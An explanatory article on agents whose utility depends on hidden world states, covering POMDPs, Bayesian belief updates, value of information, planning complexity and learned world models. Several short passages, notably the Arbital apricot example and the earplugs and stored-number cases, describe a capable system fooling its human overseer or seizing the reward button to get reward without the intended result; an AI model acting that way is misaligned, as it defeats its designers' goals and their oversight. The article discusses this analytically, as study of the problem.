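# Utility functions over a world that the agent can only observe indirectly

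## What does it mean for an agent to care about a world it cannot see?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and its environment is everything those actions might affect. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, and an ideal agent picks the actions with the highest expected number. For some agents, that number depends on the state of the environment, such as how many paperclips exist or whether a particular baby is hungry. But the agent receives only a stream of data through a camera, a screen or some other channel, usually a narrow one. It has to infer the facts on which its utility depends, and it may never learn whether it was right.

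"Caring about" something has a technical sense here that implies nothing about feelings. An agent cares about the baby's hunger if hunger is an input to its utility function and the agent ranks its actions by their predicted effect on hunger.

People routinely pursue goals about things they cannot currently see. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) gives the example of his own dogs, which are out of his sight. He is confident that they are in the kitchen, and because he hears nothing, he believes they are resting. Their happiness is one of his motives, and he judges that they are reasonably happy at the moment. He makes this judgement using a mental model built from earlier observations, but he values the condition of the dogs themselves.

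### Agent, environment and the boundary between them

In the formal model, at each step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment and gets back an observation $o_t$, which is everything that arrives through its sensors or input channel. The history $h_t = (a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$ is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy $\pi$ gives the agent's next action, or the probability of each action, for every history. The world state $s_t$ is a full description of the environment at one moment, including the parts the agent cannot see.

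A policy needs the whole history because the latest observation is often not enough to identify the state of the world. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, describe a robot navigating a large office building. When it tries to move, it sometimes stays put or overshoots, and its sensors sometimes mistake a corridor for a corner. Its evidence may suggest that it is probably in the northeast corner of the fourth or seventh floor, but possibly on the fifth. If the robot used only its latest observation to choose an action, it would do the same thing at every junction that looks alike. To do better, it has to remember its past actions and observations and use them to work out where it might be. This gives it a belief state, which assigns a probability $b(s)$ to each world state $s$, given the history.

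Expected utility is the average of the utilities of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a hungry baby has utility −10 and one that isn't hungry has utility 0, and the caregiver puts the chance of hunger at 0.7. The expected utility of the present situation is 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 0 = −7. The general formula is $\sum_s b(s)\,U(s)$, where $b(s)$ is the probability the agent assigns to state $s$ and $U$ is the utility function.

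All of this assumes a clean division between agent and environment, crossed only by actions and observations. This division is usually called the Cartesian boundary, after Descartes, who held that mind and matter are separate substances. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) illustrate it with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Because he is not in the game, he can plan his moves without having to think about himself. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic". Their main example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent, which weighs every computable environment it might be in. The boundary is an idealisation, since a real machine is a physical part of the world it acts on, but Demski and Garrabrant observe that it appears throughout the best current theories of rational agency.

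### The standard model

The standard mathematical form of the set-up is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In the version that Kaelbling and colleagues use, it has these parts:

- $S$, the set of world states;
- $A$, the set of actions;
- $\Omega$, the set of possible observations;
- $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the transition probabilities: how likely the world is to move to state $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$;
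- $O(o \mid s', a)$, the observation probabilities: how likely the agent is to observe $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything about the past that still affects what happens next.

To these parts Kaelbling and colleagues add a reward function on states and actions, which does the work of a utility function. Its argument is the hidden state. If actions cost nothing in themselves, it reduces to $U(s)$, and the agent's task is to find the policy that maximises

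$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, U(s_t)\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later utility count for less. (This is equivalent to leaving utility undiscounted and giving the run a $1-\gamma$ chance of ending at each step.) The difficulty is that $U$ depends on states, which the agent cannot observe directly, so its policy $\pi$ has to choose actions based on its history instead. As *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) notes, an agent can therefore achieve its goal without realising it.

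The agent's world model is its own account of $T$ and $O$. The states in that model are latent variables, which the agent infers and never observes directly. This formalism is decades old and still in use. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, starts from the same parts. The team's reason is that an agent with limited resources perceives only a local region, while the rest of the world keeps acting on that region.

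The word "reward" has two uses, which causes some confusion here. In a POMDP, the reward depends on the hidden state, and the agent need not receive it. In AIXI, and in much of reinforcement learning, the environment sends the agent a reward with the observation at every step, and the agent maximises the total it receives. Hibbard therefore writes the reward as one component of the observation. An agent that maximises a received signal has an observation-based utility function, even if its designer chose the signal to track something in the world.

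The *Crying Baby* problem in Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray's *Algorithms for Decision Making* is a small but complete POMDP. The baby is either hungry or sated, and the caregiver can observe only whether it is crying. At each step the caregiver feeds it, sings to it or ignores it. Feeding always sates the baby. Without food, a sated baby becomes hungry with probability 10% per step, and a hungry one stays hungry. A hungry baby normally cries 80% of the time and a sated one 10%. When the caregiver sings, these probabilities become 90% and 0%, so crying is better evidence of hunger. Each step of hunger reduces the caregiver's reward by 10 units, feeding reduces it by 5 and singing reduces it by 0.5.

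The agent incurs the full penalty whenever the baby is hungry, whether or not the baby cries, and crying alone adds no penalty.

### Four things a utility function can be about

Hunger is a fact about the environment, but a utility function could take other arguments. Xu and Hubinger's classification in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* starts from a POMDP without the reward and discount factor. They add a set of internal states, such as memories or beliefs, on the agent's side of the boundary. The environment's state produces an observation, the observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. Xu and Hubinger call these four maps "observe", "orient", "decide" and "execute".

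A utility function can attach to any of the four kinds of object in the loop. If it attaches to environmental states, the agent values how the world is. Xu and Hubinger put most traditional agents in this group, along with utilitarians who give no weight to themselves. If it attaches to observations, the agent values what comes in through its sensors. Examples are a game-playing program that values the sight of a high score and a person who would gladly spend life in a perfect simulation. If it attaches to internal states, the agent values its own condition, like a person who wants only to feel pleasure. If it attaches to actions, the agent values what it does. Xu and Hubinger's example is "twitch-bot", which has no sensors or memory and values only twitching. They also include deontologists, who judge acts by rules rather than results.

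Utility functions often depend on more than one kind of thing. For example, a utilitarian who refuses on principle to do certain things has a utility function on both environmental states and actions. Hibbard begins from a different and very broad form, the history-based utility function, which depends on the whole sequence of actions and observations.

Xu and Hubinger's paperclip maximiser shows how much an agent's observations can differ from the state of the world. The agent can reach the world only through a computer. Its environmental states are all the ways the universe could be, its observations are all the images that a 1080 by 1920 monitor can display, and its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements. Its utility is the number of paperclips in the universe, which the screen never displays. What the screen does display is sometimes correlated with the rest of the world, through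 the news for example, and the agent has to use this limited information to estimate how many paperclips there are and which keystrokes would lead to more. Xu and Hubinger concede that nobody could compute many of these functions exactly, and that a practical agent would have to approximate them.

A thermostat is much harder to classify. One can describe it as wanting to keep the room at a certain temperature, which would be a goal about the environment. But it responds only to the tiny region around its sensor, so it seems more natural to say it values a certain reading. Each reading also puts the device into exactly one internal state, so it is just as accurate to say it values that state. Less naturally, one can even say it values the act of heating when it is cold and cooling when it is hot. Xu and Hubinger find the observation-based and internal-state descriptions equally simple, and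 nothing about the device favours one over the other.

Shimi's *Locality of goals*, which contains an earlier form of the four-way division and credits it to Hubinger, offers a reason why the thermostat is so hard to place. Shimi asks how far from a system one has to look to check whether its goal has been achieved. "My sensor reads 23" can be checked at the system itself, "the room is at 23 °C" requires looking around the room, and "nobody anywhere dies of cancer" requires looking across the world. Shimi takes the thermostat example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who pointed out that nothing inside a thermostat is specific to heat, since the same mechanism, wired to other inputs and outputs, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett thought this would change gradually if the device were given a camera, a way to locate itself and the ability to reason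 about what it sensed. The more of these it had, the fewer other jobs the mechanism could do, and the better the grounds for describing its goal as being about this room.

### Same sensors, different goals

In many toy problems, it makes no difference whether an agent values states or observations, because every state produces a distinct observation. When several states can produce the same observation, two agents with the same sensors, information and beliefs can still want different things, because one may value the sensor reading itself while the other values the state of the world that the reading is meant to measure.

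The crying baby gives a case with numbers. Take two caregivers who share the same correct world model. For the first, each step with a hungry baby costs 10. For the second, each step with a crying baby costs 10. Suppose both know that the baby is sated now, look one step ahead, and ignore the effort of feeding and singing. The transition and observation probabilities then give these chances:

| Action | Baby is hungry afterwards | Baby cries |
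|---|---|---|
| Feed | 0% | 10% |
| Sing | 10% | 9% |
| Ignore | 10% | 17% |

The first caregiver feeds the baby, for an expected loss of zero. The second sings, for an expected loss of 0.9, slightly less than the 1.0 for feeding. Both would feed a baby they knew to be hungry, and they differ only in what they value. That difference matters much more if they have a fourth action, putting in earplugs. Earplugs solve the second caregiver's whole problem if its utility depends on the crying it hears, but they only deprive the first caregiver of useful evidence.

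People who build an agent usually want results in the world, but the agent receives only data. *Environmental goals*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained problems in AI alignment, describes a system whose designers want it to put one apricot on a plate. The system receives a video feed, and a reward when a person sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as the button is pressed only when an apricot is there, a system that learns to get the reward also learns to deliver the apricot. A more capable system might get the reward without delivering one, by fooling the person with a fake or taking control of the button.

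Teaching by example runs into the same ambiguity. In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a teacher shows an AI objects through a webcam and labels each one as a strawberry or not. The AI receives only patterns of pixels. The teacher means that something that caused the pixels is a strawberry, but the labels also fit the pattern of pixels itself being the strawberry.

A goal about the environment is different from a goal about the agent's own inputs, outputs and internal state, even though the agent can only check the latter. A reader who replied to Shimi's post disputed this, arguing that because a system can only check those three things, any goal "about the environment" must be a goal about them taken together. The reader is partly right. Hibbard's formula for the utility of a history averages over all the hidden events that could lie behind it, so the result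 depends only on the history and the agent's model. But the argument confuses the evidence an agent uses with the thing it evaluates. Suppose two paperclip agents each keep in memory a running estimate of the number of paperclips, and both do all their calculating inside the same kind of machine. One ranks actions by how many paperclips it predicts there will be, and the other by how large it predicts the stored number will be. If an action would overwrite the stored number with a huge one and make no paperclips, the second agent takes it, while the first sees no gain in it. The two designs are therefore different, though it is harder to say whether an outsider could always identify an agent's type from its behaviour.

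So an agent can care about a world it cannot see, in the thin sense that it has a utility function over states it only infers. The remaining questions are how such agents work and whether they are good models of real AI systems. The goals of real systems, to the extent they have any, come from training rather than from a formula that someone wrote down.

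## How does the agent get from observations to a choice?

An ideal agent that already has a correct world model can choose an action in two steps. First, a component that Kaelbling and colleagues call the state estimator turns actions and observations into a belief state. Then the policy turns the belief state into an action. The state estimator doesn't use the utility function, and observations affect the policy's choice only through the belief state.

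### Predict, then correct

Suppose the agent has belief state $b$, takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Before using the observation, it predicts where its action has probably left the world:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

It then multiplies the predicted probability of each state by the chance that this state would produce the observation, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

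$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(o \mid s'', a)\,\bar b(s'')}.$$

This correction is Bayes' rule. The denominator is the probability the agent gave to observing $o$ before it did so.

In the crying baby problem, a caregiver knows that the baby is sated, ignores it for one step and then hears it cry. The predicted chance of hunger, before accounting for the cry, is 10%. A hungry baby cries 80% of the time and a sated baby 10% of the time, so the weights are 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 for hungry and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for sated. The corrected chance of hunger is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. If the caregiver ignores the baby again and hears more crying, the prediction raises the chance to 52%, because the baby has had another step in which to get hungry, and the correction raises it to 90%.

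Both steps are necessary. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) point out in *Belief-State Engine* that leaving out the prediction gives the wrong belief state whenever the state can change, a mistake they had made in an earlier version of their algorithm. Without the prediction, the caregiver would start with a 0% chance that the baby is hungry and stay there however long the baby cried, because Bayes' rule alone can never raise a probability of zero.

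Even an observation that looks uninformative can change the belief state substantially. Kaelbling and colleagues describe four cells in a row, numbered from west to east. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent starts in one of the three identical cells, with equal probability. It moves east and does not see the goal, which leaves probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45% for the first, second and fourth cells. It moves east again, still without seeing the goal, and the probabilities become 10%, 16% and 74%. Both observations were the same, but the agent is now fairly sure that it is at the east end, because it would probably have seen the goal if it had started in either of the other two cells.

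### Why the belief state is enough

The agent can throw away its history once it has computed the belief state. To see why, consider what it needs to predict next. Given its history $h_t$ and its next action $a$, the probability that the world moves to $s'$ and produces $o$ is

$$\Pr(s', o \mid h_t, a) = O(o \mid s', a) \sum_s T(s' \mid s, a)\, b_t(s).$$

The right-hand side depends on the history only through $b_t$. The next belief state depends only on $b_t$, $a$ and $o$, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Two histories that lead to the same belief state therefore give the same predictions about all future states and observations under any plan. Since future utility depends only on future states, the agent has no reason to act differently after one history than after the other.

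In statistics, a summary with this property is called a "sufficient statistic". For the result, Kaelbling and colleagues cite Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). In the crying baby example, feeding always sates the baby, so every history that ends with a feed leads to the same belief state, in which the chance of hunger is zero, whether the baby had been quiet for an hour or screaming for three.

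The result depends on the Markov property and on a correct model. If the baby's appetite depended on how much it ate yesterday, "hungry" and "sated" would not fully describe the state, and a belief state over those two would leave out useful information.

### Turning hidden states into visible beliefs

The agent cannot see the state, but it can see its own belief state. It can therefore replace the utility of the hidden state with the average utility under its beliefs:

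$$r(b) = \sum_s b(s)\,U(s).$$

This does not change the problem. Given the history, the expected value of $U(s_t)$ is $r(b_t)$ by definition, and averaging over histories gives, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, U(s_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(b_t)\right].$$

A policy that is best for one side is best for the other. The right-hand side describes an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the current state, except that the "states" are now belief states. It is usually called the belief MDP. The standard equation for such processes, the Bellman equation, defines the value $V(b)$ of a belief state as the most discounted utility that the agent can expect from there on:

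$$V(b) = r(b) + \gamma \max_a \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b, a)\, V(b^{a,o}),$$

where $b^{a,o}$ is the belief state after taking $a$ and observing $o$. The best action is the one that achieves the maximum.

Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the new reward function may look strange, since the agent appears to be rewarded for merely believing that things are good. They answer that the state estimator uses a correct model, so the beliefs match the true probabilities and $r(b)$ is the true expected reward. Also, the average of the belief states the agent might have after the next observation, weighted by their probabilities, equals the prediction $\bar b$ that it made beforehand. The agent can therefore raise its expected confidence that the baby is sated by feeding the baby, but not by choosing what to listen for. Both points hold only if the model is correct.

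If an agent is unsure which of several models is right but can assign probabilities to them, it can treat which one is right as another hidden part of the state. This is enough for maximising expected utility, but it fails for regret, because the same history would lead to a different belief state under each candidate environment. Regret is the agent's shortfall against an agent that knew the environment from the start.

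### A batch of vaccine

Suppose an agent has to decide whether to ship or discard a batch of vaccine, which is good with probability 0.8 and otherwise spoiled. Shipping a good batch has utility +1, shipping a spoiled one has utility −2, and discarding either has utility 0. The agent cannot examine the vaccine directly, but it can see a lamp attached to a test. The lamp shows green with probability 0.9 if the batch is good and 0.2 if it is spoiled. Otherwise it shows red.

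If the probability that the batch is good is $p$, shipping has expected utility $p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2$, which is positive only when $p$ is above 2/3. Acting on the most probable state can therefore lead to a bad choice. At $p = 0.6$ the batch is probably good, but shipping it would lose 0.2 on average.

Looking at the lamp doesn't change the batch, so the prediction step leaves the probability at 0.8. The lamp shows green with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. Of this, 0.72 comes from good batches, so after green the batch is good with probability 0.72/0.76, or about 0.947. It shows red with probability 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.24. Of this, 0.08 comes from good batches, so after red the batch is good with probability 1/3.

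| Lamp | Probability of this colour | Probability that the batch is good | Expected utility of shipping | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.76 | 0.947 | 0.842 | Ship |
| Red | 0.24 | 0.333 | −1 | Discard |

With the lamp, the agent's expected utility is 0.76 × 0.842 + 0.24 × 0 = 0.64. Without it, the agent's best option is to ship every batch, which gives 3 × 0.8 − 2 = 0.40. The lamp is therefore worth 0.24, and the agent would use it if doing so reduced utility by less than that amount. A perfect test would raise expected utility to 0.80, so it would be worth 0.40.

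The gain of 0.24 comes entirely from the batches that the agent discards after a red light. The chance of shipping a spoiled batch falls from 0.20 to 0.04, which raises expected utility by 0.32. But the agent now discards a good batch with probability 0.08, which lowers expected utility by 0.08.

Now suppose the lamp is worse, and shows green for 85% of spoiled batches. After red, the batch is still good with probability 0.08/0.11, or about 0.73, which is above 2/3, so the agent ships the batch whichever colour it sees. This lamp carries information, since it moves the probability from 0.80 to either 0.73 or 0.81, but it is worth nothing to the agent. The original lamp would also be worth nothing if 95% of batches were good, because even a red light would leave the probability at about 0.70.

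The agent pays for information only because it might lead to a better action. Nothing in its utility function rewards certainty.

A graph shows the same point. With the option of discarding, the value of a belief is the larger of 0 and $3p - 2$, so it stays at 0 until $p$ reaches 2/3 and then rises in a straight line. An observation can lead to several later beliefs, whose average is the present belief. If they all lie on the same side of the bend at 2/3, the average of their values equals the present value, and the observation is worth nothing. If they lie on both sides, the average is higher. Kaelbling and colleagues show that the value function for any finite number of steps is likewise made of flat pieces and never bends downwards, so free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. They describe the function as a bowl, because the agent does worst in the middle,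 where it is very uncertain, and better near the edges, where it can choose an action that suits the actual state.

### Paying more than once

In the lamp example, the agent makes one observation before one decision. In the tiger problem, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent has to decide how much evidence to gather before acting. It faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door yields +10, and opening the tiger's door yields −100. Listening yields −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the tiger is placed behind one of the two at random and the problem starts again.

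With no evidence, opening a door has an expected utility of (10 − 100)/2 = −45, so listening is better. One sound from the left makes the agent 85% sure that the tiger is there, but opening the other door still has an expected utility of −6.5. A second sound from the same side raises the probability to about 97% and the expected utility of opening the other door to about 6.7. In the long-run discounted problem, the optimal policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If listening is accurate only 65% of the time, the difference must be five.

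The number of steps left also affects the choice. With two steps to go, the agent always listens first, even if it is already certain where the tiger is. Opening a door immediately would reset the problem and leave it not knowing where the tiger is for its last move, so it does better to wait. With one step to go and no evidence, it also listens, even though it has no later decision to improve. The agent cannot avoid a penalty by doing nothing, and listening has the smallest expected penalty of the three actions.

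In a POMDP, listening is an action like any other. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that almost every action both changes the world and provides information. A robot that stops to ask for directions uses time, and one that drives into a wall learns that it was in a dead end. The Bellman equation accounts for both effects without a separate term for information.

The tiger policy also shows that an agent may not need to calculate its belief state while acting. Here the agent only has to count how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues extract this counter automatically from the solution of the belief MDP. For some other problems, no finite memory is enough for optimal behaviour.

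### What it costs to be exact

Updating a belief state is simple when there are few states. Finding the best policy is much harder, because a plan has to specify what to do after every possible sequence of observations. With the caregiver's three actions and two possible observations, a ten-step plan specifies an action at 1,023 points, so there are $3^{1023}$ possible plans, a number with 489 digits. Good algorithms discard most plans without examining them, but in 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that even their own became impractical beyond roughly 15 states and 15 observations.

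Planning is still difficult in the belief MDP because there are infinitely many belief states, even with only two world states. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026) explain in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* that a finite grid can replace these belief states, but that the number of grid points needed for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Complexity theory suggests that exact planning is hard in itself, not only for the algorithms found so far. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that planning for a fixed number of steps with partly observed states is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. Planning is in this class because a computer can work through the tree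 of possible actions and observations one branch at a time, reusing the same memory. "Complete" means that every other problem in PSPACE can be efficiently translated into this one. A fast algorithm for exact planning would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in PSPACE, including those in the better-known class NP, and most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

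The same planning problem can be solved in polynomial time if the agent can see the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that it is NP-complete if the agent receives no observations. That case is probably easier than the partly observed one because a blind agent's plan is a single list of actions, with no branches for different observations. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also showed that, even with unlimited computation beforehand, an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy using only polynomial time and memory while it acts.

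The theorem counts each step of the plan towards the size of the problem. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) know of no result for the version that writes the number of steps as an ordinary numeral, so that a million steps take only seven digits. Their paper, *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, extends the theorem to an agent that has several candidate models without probabilities for them and wants the best guarantee across all of them. This agent has to keep a separate belief state for each model and may have to choose its actions at random, but its planning problem is still PSPACE-complete.

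Exact planning is impossible in general when the number of steps is unlimited. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that it is undecidable whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. Their proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, simple machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between a finite number of states. No algorithm can always determine whether such a machine accepts some string with more than a given probability. A blind agent faces the same problem, with actions in place of symbols. It could try longer and longer sequences of actions and would eventually find one that works if one exists, but otherwise the search would never end, and the agent could never be sure that it should stop.

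Madani and colleagues proved the same for several ways of adding up rewards over an infinite run, including the discounted sum. With discounting, however, an agent can get as close as it likes to the best value, because late steps contribute almost nothing. In the crying baby problem, the penalty at each step is at most 15, so with a discount factor of 0.9 everything after the first 92 steps changes the total by less than 0.01. An agent can plan for those 92 steps and ignore the rest. It remains undecidable whether the best value reaches an exact threshold, since the true value might be so close to the threshold that no approximation can show whether it does.

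Limiting how far ahead the agent plans turns an impossible problem into a very hard one, and accepting a slightly worse policy doesn't remove the difficulty. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, no efficient algorithm is likely to guarantee a policy whose value is within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best policy's value.

These results concern the worst case, and many individual problems are easy. The caregiver's belief state is a single number, and a laptop can solve that problem almost instantly. Dobson and colleagues identify a broad class of easier problems, which they call $\rho$-decodable POMDPs. In these, whichever state the world is in, a guess based on the latest observation alone is right with probability at least $\rho$. The vaccine lamp meets this condition with $\rho = 0.8$ because guessing "good" on green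 and "spoiled" on red is right for 90% of good batches and 80% of spoiled ones. Over enough steps, at least one such guess is almost certainly correct, and a planner that could tell which one could ignore everything before it. The planner can't tell, but it can keep track of the possibilities. For any fixed $\rho$, this gives a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential.

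This guarantee is useful mainly to agents with good sensors. For each observation, the guessed probabilities of all the states sum to 1, so $\rho$ is at most the number of possible observations divided by the number of states. For the paperclip maximiser, which has one monitor and a whole universe of possible states, $\rho$ is practically zero and the guarantee is useless. The theorem also does not directly cover utility functions on hidden states, because Dobson and colleagues define rewards on observations. An agent with a narrow view of a large world can still use the ideal procedure as a standard, but it has to act on an approximation.

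## What must an approximate world model get right?

A world described by 40 yes-or-no variables has $2^{40}$ possible states, or about 1.1 trillion. An exact belief state needs a probability for each one, which takes nearly nine terabytes at eight bytes per number, and the agent has to revise them all after every observation. With 300 such variables, hardly enough to describe one office, there are more states than atoms in the observable universe. If the variables were independent, 300 probabilities would be enough, but real variables rarely are. For example, one power cut switches off the lights, the fridge and the alarm. An agent in a realistic world therefore has to leave out most of the detail, and it may leave out something its utility depends on.

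### Sampling beliefs and states

Some approximations start from a correct model and reduce the work of planning. In *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs*, Pineau, Gordon and Thrun (2011) focused on planning because robots could already update beliefs over a million states in real time. They wanted to limit what they call the "curse of history", the rapid growth in possible histories as an agent plans further ahead.

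Each flat piece of the value function gives the value of one plan. Pineau and colleagues' point-based value iteration picks a sample of belief states and keeps only the best plan for each one, so it never keeps more plans than there are sampled beliefs. It loses any plan that is best only at beliefs outside the sample.

That loss can be serious. In the vaccine example, suppose the planner samples only the beliefs that the batch is good with probability 0.8 and 0.947. Shipping is best at both, so the planner drops the option of discarding. After a red light it ships a batch with an expected utility of −1. Adding the belief 1/3 to the sample fixes this. Pineau and colleagues therefore recommend sampling beliefs that the agent can actually reach from its starting point. They prove that the error in value is at most

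$$\frac{(R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step and $\delta$ is the largest distance from any reachable belief to the nearest sampled one. Their planner handled problems with about a thousand states.

For much larger worlds, even one exact belief update takes too much computation. *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) introduced POMCP, an algorithm that represents the belief state by a collection of sampled states, called particles. To update it, the agent picks a particle at random, runs it through a simulator with the action it took, and keeps the result only if the simulated observation matches the real one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 particles are good batches and 200 are spoiled, and the lamp shows red. On average, the simulator shows red for 80 of the good batches and 160 of the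 spoiled ones. One third of the particles kept are therefore good, which matches Bayes' rule. The agent repeats the process until it has 1,000 particles again.

To plan, POMCP starts each simulated run from a random particle and records the average return after each sequence of actions and observations. It mostly picks actions that have done well so far, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried. Silver and Veness prove that these averages converge to the optimal values for any finite number of steps if the belief state is correct. They used POMCP on a version of Battleship with about $10^{18}$ states and a partially observable Pac-Man with about $10^{56}$.

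This method often misses rare states. If a state has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 particles will miss it about 90% of the time. Suppose that state is a disaster with utility −100,000. It should lower the agent's expected utility by 10, but the agent usually plans as if it were impossible, because it samples states by their probability regardless of how much they matter. Particles can also lose their variety over a long run, until none matches what the agent observes. Silver and Veness counter this by adding random noise to existing particles.

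### Learned summaries of the history

Point-based value iteration needs a known model, and POMCP needs a simulator. An agent with neither can learn a model and the state representation that model uses. An encoder $\phi$ maps the history $h_t$ to a latent state $z_t = \phi(h_t)$, a list of numbers with no predefined meaning.

One widely used design is the recurrent state-space model, which Islam and Huber (2026) describe in *Dynamics-Aligned Representation Learning under Induced Partial Observability*. It has four learned parts. The first predicts the next latent state from the previous one and the action, and the second revises that prediction using the new observation. These two parts are learned versions of the predict and correct steps in an exact belief update. The third reconstructs the observation from the latent state, and the fourth predicts the reward. Training penalises errors in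 the reconstruction and the predicted reward, and any gap between the predicted and revised latent states. The latent state can lose information that reduces none of these penalties.

The prediction step may also learn too little. If the current image nearly reveals the state, the network can rely on the image instead of predicting, but a planner has no images of the future. Islam and Huber hid random parts of each image during training, which forced the network to predict more. This improved planning on three of four simulated control tasks. It made almost no difference on the fourth, balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because the pole could already swing out of view.

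A recurrent model overwrites its summary at every step, so it cannot recover a detail it has dropped. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, keeps past observations and computes a new summary from them each time. It can return to an early detail, but only within the history it can hold. An external memory can cover longer periods, though the agent still loses whatever it fails to store or retrieve. *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints* (Kim, 2026) describes memories that retrieve stored records or keep a spatial map, so that a place looks the same when the agent returns to it.

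### Enough for what?

A compressed state can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose an agent in a vaccine store learns, when a batch arrives, whether its box is blue or white, whether the vaccine has spoiled, and whether the batch is large or small. All boxes are the same size, and once a box is on the shelf, the agent's camera shows only its colour. Shipping a good batch has utility +1 if it is small and +2 if it is large. Shipping a spoiled batch has utility −2 if it is small and −4 if it is large. Discarding any batch has utility 0. The agent never learns what happened to the batches it shipped.

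| What the agent remembers | Predicts the camera image? | Predicts the utility of shipping? | Chooses correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | No | Not reliably |
| Condition and size | No | Yes | Yes |
| Condition only | No | No | Yes |

The agent that remembers only the colour predicts every image perfectly but has nothing to base its decision on. The agent that remembers only the condition always makes the right choice, even though it doesn't know how much is at stake.

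Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, set out three conditions of this kind for problems with many steps. The weakest is that two histories with the same latent state must have the same optimal value for every action:

$$\phi(h) = \phi(h') \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(h,a) = Q^*(h',a) \text{ for all } a,$$

where $Q^*(h,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ after history $h$ and acting optimally from then on. This is enough for choosing well, and slightly more than enough, since remembering only the vaccine's condition fails it.

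A stronger condition is that the latent state predicts both the expected reward and the next latent state. Neither is sufficient alone. Picking up a key may earn nothing until the agent reaches a door, so a state that predicts only the next reward can omit the key. If the state only has to predict the next latent state, it can meet that requirement perfectly by never changing, even though it then contains no information.

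The strongest condition is that the latent state predicts the expected reward and the next observation, and that the agent can update the state from its previous value, the latest action and the new observation. This condition implies the second, which implies the first, but Ni and colleagues show that the reverse does not hold. Even the strongest condition lists reward separately from observations. Without the reward requirement, an encoder that kept only the box's colour would meet it.

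An exact belief state avoids the problem because, as Kim points out, it is sufficient for any reward defined on the hidden states. A compressed state is sufficient only for some of these rewards. If the store's manager started to care about sending out matching boxes, the agent that had kept only condition and size would have to build a new compressed state from scratch.

### How small errors grow

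Compression also makes predictions less accurate, and a planner uses them many steps in a row. The simulation lemma limits how much this can matter. Suppose that the model has the same states as the world and that utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. In every state, under any policy, the model's probabilities for the next state differ from the true ones by at most $\epsilon_T$, adding up the absolute differences, and its expected utility is wrong by at most $\epsilon_R$. Then for any policy followed for $H$ steps, the predicted total utility differs from the true total by at most

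$$\epsilon_R H + \epsilon_T\,\frac{H(H-1)}{4}.$$

The first term adds up the errors in utility, one per step. The second is larger because a transition error has lasting effects. It puts up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability on the wrong states (the sum of differences counts each misplaced portion twice), and this can change the utility of every later step. An error at the first step can affect $H-1$ later steps, an error at the second $H-2$, and so on, which adds up to $H(H-1)/2$. With discounting, the bound is

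$$\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

so the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of $H$. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh in 2002 and draws the same contrast: the loss from transition errors grows with the square of the horizon, so errors in reward are less serious.

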